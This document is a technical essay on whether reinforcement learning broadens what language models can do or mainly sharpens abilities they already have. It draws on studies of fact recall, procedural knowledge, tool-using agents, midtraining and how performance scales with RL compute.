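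Suppose a model must guess the year a university opened and is equally likely to pick any of 500 years. A group of eight rollouts then contains the right year about 1.6% of the time. Each pass-or-fail reward carries about 0.02 bits on average, so the model needs more than 400 rollouts to get the nine bits that one sentence of training text would have given it. If it must guess the exact day, only about one group in 23,000 contains the answer. A correct guess also doesn't help the model date any other university, whereas practice on one equation can help it solve the next.

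In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The models answered without reasoning, and another model judged each answer right or wrong. Yang and colleagues removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the three models' accuracy rose from 21–30% to 34–46%. On SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately difficult factual questions, it stayed at about 4–5%.

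*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found much the same when a model could reason before answering. Ma and Hewitt used RL to train OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. When answers had to match the reference wording exactly, the trivia gain was almost three times as large, so RL had also taught the model how to phrase its answers.

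### RL and the recall of stored facts

The models in these experiments improved on facts that RL had never shown them. The most likely explanation is that they had stored those facts in pretraining but seldom produced them. To check, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before RL. They then looked at the questions where the model's single most likely answer was wrong. RL fixed about 52% of these when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the models from before RL did nearly as well as those trained with RL, which is the sharpening pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

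The model gained most from training on questions it seemed unable to answer. Training only on questions it had failed in all 128 attempts produced 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 31% for questions it usually got right. Over the many rollouts of a training run, the model did produce some right answers to the questions it had failed, and RL then reinforced them. Results on SimpleQA show that this has a limit. Part of the gain may also have come from guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer.

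Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at that club.

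GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Increasing model size mainly improved storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

On this evidence, frontier models would gain more from recalling facts better than from storing more of them. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, because it is a standard source of training text and covers relatively well-known subjects. On the most obscure questions in Li's test, the best models scored only about 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

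It is less obvious why reasoning should help with a question that doesn't need to be worked out in steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the extra tokens gave the model more computation before it answered.

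The rest of the benefit came from what the model wrote, which tended to include related facts that made the answer easier to reach. When Gekhman and colleagues moved those facts from the reasoning into the question, the model recovered most of the benefit with reasoning switched off. But false facts in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely.

Turning reasoning on nearly doubled coverage over 100 attempts in some cases, so a coverage test that makes a base model answer without reasoning first can understate what pretraining stored.

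### Fact recall in larger and smaller models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a small model, Flash, and a large one, Pro, in the same generation, which allows a cleaner comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports their scores on SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version of SimpleQA, and on problems from HMMT, a competition for high-school students.

| Model and setting | SimpleQA Verified | HMMT, February 2026 |
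|---|---|---|
| Flash, no reasoning | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| Flash, maximum reasoning | 34.1% | 94.8% |
| Pro, no reasoning | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Pro, maximum reasoning | 57.9% | 95.2% |

Reasoning made the two models almost equal in mathematics but left Flash well behind on facts. Even with maximum reasoning, Flash recalled less than Pro did without any. DeepSeek says it expected this because a model with more parameters retains more knowledge from pretraining. The near-tie in mathematics reflects distillation as well as RL, since DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into the final one. Pro also kept a clear lead on some harder tasks, such as those done in a computer terminal (67.9% to 56.9%).

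Models from different developers also vary far more in recall than in competition mathematics. In the same report, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6% on SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 45.3%. All three scored between 94% and 98% on HMMT.

Some of that difference in recall comes from how willing models are to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models not to decline, which cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. Cautious models' low scores in older tables may therefore reflect post-training, which teaches models when to answer.

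Scores from OpenAI's models suggest that reasoning training adds little to recall. On Li's questions, the reasoning model o3 scored 76.9%, well above GPT-4o's 65.4% but about the same as the 77.2% scored by GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers. The Pro version of GPT-5, which uses more computation on each answer, scored only 1.2 points above the ordinary version. Some newer models scored higher than o3, such as Claude Fable 5 with 80.5% and GPT-5.5 with 82.6%, but many scored lower, including GPT-5.1 with 68.7% and GPT-5.4 with 72.3%. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so these scores can't show how much of any gain came from a larger base model.

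DeepSeek's previous generation is often cited as an example of strong reasoning with less knowledge. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports results close to GPT-5's on reasoning tests, such as 93.1% on AIME 2025 compared with GPT-5's 94.6%, and attributes them to an RL budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. In its conclusion, the paper acknowledges that the model's world knowledge is narrower than that of leading proprietary models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", and says that DeepSeek plans to fix this with more pretraining. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, which collects published results, lists scores of 28% for V3.2, 51% for GPT-5 and 69% for Gemini 3 Pro.

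DeepSeek did not test that explanation by training the same model with more compute, and its earlier report gives another cause. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 trailed GPT-4o on SimpleQA because DeepSeek devoted more training tokens to Chinese knowledge, and V3 did exceptionally well on the Chinese version of the test. V4-Pro showed the same pattern, trailing Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 18 points on SimpleQA Verified but by only 1.5 on Chinese SimpleQA. What a model knows therefore depends on which text it is trained on as well as on the amount of compute.

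### Where procedures come from

Pretraining also supplies procedures, but in a different way from facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how much individual pretraining documents influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on different documents. For simple mathematics, they showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code, but usually did not contain the answer. The same documents also tended to matter for many questions of the same type.

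This helps explain why RL helps much more with procedures than with facts. A model that has learned a method from many documents can use it on a new problem at least occasionally, and one success reinforces a method that works on thousands of other problems. RL can also teach a model to combine methods, as it did with Yuan and colleagues' string functions.

But procedures also depend on earlier training. In the arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, RL never produced a solution method that earlier training had left out. Practice on some tasks also does not always help with others. DeepSeek built 1,827 artificial environments in which a model uses tools to complete tasks such as planning a trip. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that RL in these environments improved results on three tool-use benchmarks the model had not trained on, while RL limited to coding and search did not. This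 RL also started from existing ability, because DeepSeek had kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

### Problems that need both

Scientific problems are a good test of the distinction because they require both facts and methods. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents 144 pairs of short problems that need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, one problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the other is to find the acidity of a solution. Both require recalling a formula, inserting the numbers and calculating.

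Abdaljalil and colleagues then compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of five models or model families. In 69 cases, the reasoning version solved at least one problem of a pair that the non-reasoning version had missed. In 63 of these, it improved on only one of the two problems. They conclude that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve knowledge, since a better procedure should have helped with both.

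The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. If improvements this rare had fallen on problems at random, only about two of the 69 cases would have involved both problems, so chance alone would produce mostly one-sided improvements. The problems also take only three to five steps, so better reasoning would be hard to detect.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative experiment in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about each problem and gave them to smaller models along with the question. They also trained the smaller models on R1's written reasoning in mathematics and science. The table shows the results on GPQA's science questions.

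| Help given to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 28% |
| Reasoning training | 41% | 39% |
| Facts from R1 | 47% | 44% |
| Both | 54% | 55% |

Giving the model facts helped more than training it to reason, and doing both helped most. The training was SFT on another model's reasoning, so RL might have given a different result. The facts also provided more than knowledge, because R1 had already selected the relevant ones, and a list of relevant facts can suggest how to solve the problem.

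Training can improve how well a model selects relevant facts. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone, then extracted the facts these models used on science questions and gave them to the same models without the mathematics training. With these facts, the Qwen model without that training scored 63.7% on a broad academic test, compared with 59.0% when it received facts from its own reasoning. When the researchers quizzed it on the new facts, it answered about as well as the trained model. The reasoning training had made the model better at bringing up relevant facts without teaching it any science.

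Search tools can fill some of the gaps in a model's knowledge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on questions answered from memory. On a separate set answered with web search, Gemini scored 84% and Claude scored 73%.

Scientific problems often don't name the thing to look up, which makes search less effective. One chemistry problem in Li and colleagues' collection involves an unnamed metal that is abundant in the Earth's crust and reacts with both acids and bases. A search engine can supply the atomic mass of aluminium, but the solver first has to recognise that the metal is aluminium, or at least that identifying it is the next step. A model that has never learned the relevant chemistry may be unable to write a useful query.

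Results from agents that search the web fit this idea but don't prove it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 83.4% for Pro and 73.2% for Flash, a much smaller gap than in recall from memory. Pro may be better at choosing what to search for, but it also does better on other long tasks with tools, so we can't tell from these scores whether its lead comes from wider knowledge or greater skill.

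## Do long tasks with tools escape the limit?

The strongest case against a ceiling comes from agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result, and chooses its next action. One attempt can take hundreds of these turns, whereas nearly all the tests behind the strict ceiling claim required a single answer.

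### How reliability compounds

Suppose a task takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^30.

| Success rate per step | Success rate over 30 steps | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 70% | 1 in 44,000 | 2.3% |
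| 80% | 1 in 800 | 72% |
| 90% | 4.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 74% | almost 100% |

A model that gets each step of a 30-step task right half the time can already do every step, but it would complete the whole task only about once in a billion attempts. If RL raised the success rate per step to 99%, it would only have sharpened the steps, but the model would complete the task about three times in four. At any feasible number of attempts, researchers would count this as a problem that the trained model could solve and the base model could not. Whether RL has sharpened an old ability or added a new one can therefore depend on whether researchers score steps or whole tasks.

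*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before the success rate falls to 50%. The answer is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is the reliability of each step. This gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so an increase of 0.9 percentage points makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The formula assumes that reliability stays constant throughout the task, but the paper found that it doesn't, and that models can sometimes correct their mistakes.

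Compounding also makes RL harder to start, because a model that is 50% reliable at each step will almost never earn a reward on a 30-step task. Shorter tasks can get learning started, as the smaller star puzzles did for Prakash and Buvanesh's model. At 50% per step, the model completes a five-step task about once in 32 attempts. If practice on such tasks raised its reliability to 80% per step, it would complete the 30-step task about once in 800 attempts and could begin to learn from it.

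### What the environment adds

With tools, a failed step need not end the task. Suppose that tests reveal every failure and the model can try each step up to seven times. If each try has a 50% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the 30-step task succeeds 79% of the time. The run takes about 60 turns instead of 30, and the chance of success per try is still 50%. Retrying works only if the model can see and undo its mistakes, and if it tries something different after a failure.

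Tools also supply information that isn't in the model's parameters, such as which line of a new program caused an error. Some questions cannot be answered with a single search, however many times the model tries. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film has to look up the director's name before it can search for the director's nationality.

However, a base model with the same tools gets the same information, so a high score with tools is evidence against a ceiling only if the base model scores lower with the same tools and number of turns.

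### RL on software tasks

Several groups have trained agents from open models with RL and published scores from before and after training. Most used SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and pass the project's tests. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with RL alone. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists that agent's score before training, along with the scores of SkyRL-Agent, a smaller agent trained without a teacher model. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports RL with up to 200 turns per attempt, and *SWE-Master* (2026) reports RL after SFT on models of two sizes.

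| Agent and starting model | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| SkyRL-Agent, Qwen3-14B | SWE-bench Verified | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| SWE-Universe, Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |
| SWE-Master, Qwen3-4B after SFT | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| SWE-Master, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after SFT | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |

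Some of these gains are large, but they are gains in pass@1, which sharpening can produce. DeepSWE solved 71.0% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts. To show that RL had widened coverage, that figure would have to exceed Qwen3-32B's score over 16 attempts. Before training, the SWE-Universe team also removed tasks that were too hard for the starting model, so RL worked on tasks the model could sometimes solve. Memorisation is another concern. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after it found that frontier models could reproduce some reference fixes from memory.

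*T1* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. It trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on tasks in a computer terminal. SFT raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 49.4%, and RL then added another 14.6 points, nearly three quarters of the total gain. But RL applied directly to the starting model raised the score only to 47.2%, less than SFT alone had achieved. The direct run used a pass-or-fail reward on a single collection of tasks, so the missing SFT may not be the only reason it did worse.

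### Coverage over attempts and turns

A coverage test for agents has to limit both the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) call the resulting measure pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each has at most T turns.

Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained to answer questions by searching ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. One was trained with RL and the other with SFT on example runs, both using the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

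| Type of question | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the starting model scored slightly higher than the RL-trained model with one attempt (36.3% compared with 33.5%), but the RL-trained model overtook it at about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. SFT preserved coverage in Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments but reduced it here, perhaps because the model learned to imitate a narrow set of examples. Over 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model tried about 15 different sequences of searches, while the starting model tried 40 and the RL-trained model 45.

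The gain in coverage is small but probably real. Across both kinds of search question, the RL-trained model solved ten questions that the starting model did not, and failed two that the starting model solved. A split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But Zhai and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the starting model could not solve the ten questions with any number of attempts, because a model that solves a question once in 100 attempts will often fail 64 times in a row. They also describe the mechanism as reweighting, meaning that RL favours strategies the starting model already had. The trained model's attempts are more varied, which might explain much of the result, since variety can raise coverage while lowering pass@1.

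Larger gains appear in Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, which tested four kinds of task. With enough turns, the RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. With few turns, the advantage disappeared. These are the results for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, with eight attempts per task:

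| Task (maximum turns) | Base, a quarter of the turns | RL, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes (70) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming with tests (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Calling software functions (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying a database (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

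To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter base model and its RL-trained version in the same situations partway through a task and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored the actions exactly on the grid and with unit tests in programming. The trained model's actions were better in only 43% of situations on the grid and 47% in programming. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, the trained model's next action was better in about two thirds of cases. After such a mistake, it completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

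So RL had mostly taught the models to recover, which helps only when there are turns left. It had not made the average step more reliable, although the simplest version of the compounding argument suggests it would. The weakness with few turns came from the training set-up. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during RL, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 45.5% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns, slightly more than its base model.

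They also compared the probability each model assigned to whole runs. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly the same probabilities as its own actions. Over a complete successful run, though, the small differences multiplied, and the run was about e^228, or 10^99, times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. That ratio exaggerates the gap in ability because it applies to one exact sequence of words, including the reasoning, and the base model might solve the same task in different words.

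Cursor, which makes a code editor, saw a change in the same direction in a much larger model, Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters. During RL, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose on held-out tasks. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for shrinking coverage in mathematics, where their model trained on each problem up to 20 times.

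### Gains beyond the training length

All these comparisons stop at a fixed number of turns. An agent might keep improving if it could work longer than it ever did in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research institute Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that can do this from models that can't.

Suppose RL used at most 100,000 reasoning tokens per task. A model might stop benefiting from extra tokens at about that amount, or it might keep improving with a million or more, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". Tillman measures from a level N so that a single very long training task doesn't change the conclusion, and chooses N so that tasks using no more than N each account for 99% of the training compute.

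Tillman describes the improvement beyond N with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain divided by the gain the earlier trend predicted. For example, if a model scores 50% at N and 55% at ten times N, but the trend predicted 60%, the slope is 0.5.

According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably belonged to the first kind, and developers began to achieve compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Extrapolation should be easier in mathematics or computer security, where a model can check its own progress. Outsiders can rarely verify whether a model extrapolates, because developers don't publish how much compute they used per task in training.

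One obstacle to long tasks is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarise its work and continue from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so RL made summaries that led to success more likely. A model that has learned to summarise its work well could in principle continue past the longest run in its training.

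Compute extrapolation would weaken the practical ceiling claim if it came from RL. Developers could train a model on tasks short enough for it to succeed sometimes, and it could then solve longer tasks on which it had never earned a reward. But long runs might be productive because of a better base model instead. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores with high spending that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. New models usually differ in both pretraining and RL, so this observation doesn't show which was responsible.

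### Agent behavior from midtraining

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that RL on agents usually starts from a base model already trained on some examples of agents at work. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that post-training depends on what the base model can do, and that some of the reasoning that agents need "may not be learnable through post-training alone". It proposes midtraining on records of agents finding files, editing them, calling tools and running tests.

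Midtraining for agent work has become common. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models that use it. The paper, from Nvidia, describes midtraining data that was 10% agent transcripts, which were drawn from more than a million runs. The transcripts were meant to teach skills such as testing changes and recovering from failures. Zhu and colleagues found that recovery was the skill RL had strengthened most.

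Midtraining improved coverage before any RL. With 500 billion tokens of midtraining before the same SFT, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 77.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks within three attempts, up from 72.3%, and 45.4% of tasks on the harder SWE-bench Pro, up from 41.5%. The share of SWE-bench Pro runs that failed because the model ran out of room for text fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. In a smaller experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 59.7% without midtraining, 60.5% with midtraining but no transcripts, and 63.5% with midtraining that included the transcripts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be noise. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) also found that agent midtraining improved results after the same post-training, and that the gains continued through 340 billion tokens.

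For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the developers produced midtraining transcripts by running an agent on more than a million tasks and keeping the valid, complete runs. The agents that write such transcripts are usually finished models that have had RL. Behavior that RL strengthened in one model can therefore enter the next model's training as text, and in a test that starts from the new base model, that behavior will count as the base model's own. So the benefits of midtraining on transcripts are weak evidence that ordinary pretraining sets the limit.

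#### Do stronger bases gain more?

Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of further training on code, then gave each version the same SFT and RL. Their rewards after RL ranked as the practical ceiling claim predicts, with the lowest-loss version earning the highest reward. Three versions of one model are a small sample, and lower loss on code may help less with other tasks.

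Zhu and colleagues' results also mostly fit. With GRPO and all the turns, the 8-billion-parameter model finished ahead of the 4-billion-parameter one on all four tasks. But with GiGPO, an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps, the smaller model finished five points ahead on the grid task. After RL with GRPO, the smaller model also beat the larger model's pre-RL score on three of the four tasks. A weaker base can overtake a stronger one that has had no RL, but it usually finishes behind when both get the same training.

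It is less clear that stronger base models gain more from RL. In *SWE-Master*, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.6. Each gain is about 8% of the tasks the model had failed before RL, so the two models may have benefited about equally. The comparison is rough because they came from different Qwen generations. *Tmax* (2026) reports that one RL recipe for terminal tasks worked on models from several families, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Its 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of much larger models from earlier work.

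### How to separate the two explanations

A developer could test the two explanations by midtraining two copies of one base model on equal amounts of software data, with agent transcripts included for only one. Both copies would then get the same RL until neither improved. If RL alone can build agent behavior, the copy without transcripts should eventually catch up. If it levelled off at a lower score, even with a curriculum of gradually longer tasks, that would be good evidence that RL depends on behavior the base has already seen. If it caught up but needed far more compute than adding the transcripts would have taken, that would weaken the ceiling claims and strengthen the case for spending on midtraining.

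Researchers would need to give the models before and after RL thousands of attempts and generous turn limits. They could also start both models from the same points within a task and record how often each completes the next stage. If multiplying the base model's success rates on each stage predicted its failure on the whole task, RL could have created the apparent new ability by making those stages more reliable. If the trained model regularly completed a stage that the base model never completed in thousands of attempts, even when started at that stage, compounded gains in reliability could not explain the improvement.

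## Does reinforcement learning keep paying off as more compute is spent on it?

A long plateau in an RL run can end in a sudden jump, as it did on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, so it is hard to tell when a model has stopped improving. Researchers have therefore begun to fit curves to RL runs and check whether the early part of a run predicts the rest.

### How researchers measure the return

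The usual chart plots a model's pass rate against the RL compute used so far, on an axis where each step multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on this chart means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that substantial progress would show up as a steeper line or a higher plateau. Reducing the compute needed for every result by the same factor only shifts the curve to the left.

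Comparisons between RL and pretraining also depend on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently. If the rates were 30% and 10%, an RL stage with as many GPU-hours as pretraining would perform only a third as many FLOP.

These charts normally show pass@1, which can rise while coverage falls. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. But on the BoxNet puzzle, which the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%.

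### The S-shaped law

The largest public study of returns to RL compute used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, after SFT on written reasoning. Every 100 steps, they gave it 16 attempts at each of 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The average pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

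R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the RL compute spent so far and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

In the standard run, A was 61%, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. Under the formula, the run reaches half of its total gain at 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% at twice that and 93% at four times that. If the steepness, B, were 1, the last two figures would be 67% and 80%.

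To test the law, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the curve's prediction. According to the fitted curve, the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, so the second 50,000 GPU-hours added only about 5% of that gain.

The prediction depends on choosing the right kind of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to results from the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%.

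### What moved the asymptote

Several changes to the run raised the asymptote as well as changing how quickly the model approached it:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
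| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about two points for the asymptote, so these differences are probably real. Longer rollouts and larger batches slowed early progress, so a developer who compared the runs after a few thousand GPU-hours would have picked the wrong one.

Other choices mainly affected speed, including how to average the training signal over tokens and rollouts, how to scale the advantages, and how to keep the chips busy while the model generated new rollouts. Khatri and colleagues also put problem selection in this group, although in one test they raised the asymptote by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

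A rounding error had one of the largest effects. It caused the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the model to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 52% to 61%. Someone who saw only the earlier run could have mistaken the 52% asymptote for the base model's limit.

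Even the effect of the precision fix depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached about the same asymptote. The same was true of most other components they removed one at a time. An asymptote therefore describes one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and the paper's formula assumes a "fixed model and training data". The runs also went through the same problems many times, so new problems might have changed the asymptote.

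The larger model's result fits the practical ceiling claim. Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token and has many more in total, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. But this is a single comparison between models that differ in design and pretraining as well as size.

### Straight line or S-curve?

The middle of an S-curve is almost straight, so a short run cannot show where the curve will level off. This is why Shen and colleagues, whose chess experiments link returns from RL to pretraining loss, used a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

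Cheng and colleagues fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both shapes matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included 5,000 coding problems began to flatten, as the S-curve predicted. Both shapes predicted mathematics scores better than coding and planning scores, so a forecast that is reliable for the training subject may fail on others.

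Developers of larger models report log-linear gains from reinforcement learning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that performance on problems the model had not trained on improved smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" for a trillion-parameter model.

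These reports show that RL was still helping when the runs ended. They are weaker evidence that it has no limit, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so any straight-line trend must eventually flatten. Developers can replace solved problems with harder ones, but the trend on the old problems does not show how quickly pass rates on the new ones will rise with more compute.

### How much one rollout teaches

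There is also a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL gives a model far less information per unit of compute than pretraining does.

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each pretraining token supplies about 3 new bits. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole rollout. It reaches that maximum when the model succeeds half the time, because the result is then hardest to predict. If p is the success rate, the average information in bits is

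−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table compares one rollout with pretraining on the same number of tokens.

| Tokens in the rollout | Success rate | Bits from the reward | Bits from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.47 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 3,000,000 |

The last row is Ord's rough guess for tasks that take a person more than an hour. The gap grows as developers train on longer tasks, because rollouts get longer while the reward still carries at most one bit.

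These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and models retain much less. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of two bits of facts per parameter, it would store 0.2 bits per training token rather than 3. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens would then still leave about 2,000 bits in the model, compared with at most one from the rollout.

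### Why a few bits may be enough

One reply is that rewards can carry more information. If a program faces 20 tests and the reward is the number it passes, the reward has 21 possible values and can convey up to 4.4 bits. Developers can also score the intermediate steps, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that using another model to do so requires more compute. Ord accepts that richer rewards could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score.

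RL may also need very little information, because it can reuse what the model has already learned. Choosing one of 1,000 known methods takes about ten bits, and the model can then apply that method to every similar problem. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this kind of selection when they compared 16 answers per question from a Qwen model before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16, though 16 answers are too few to show that the strategy was new.

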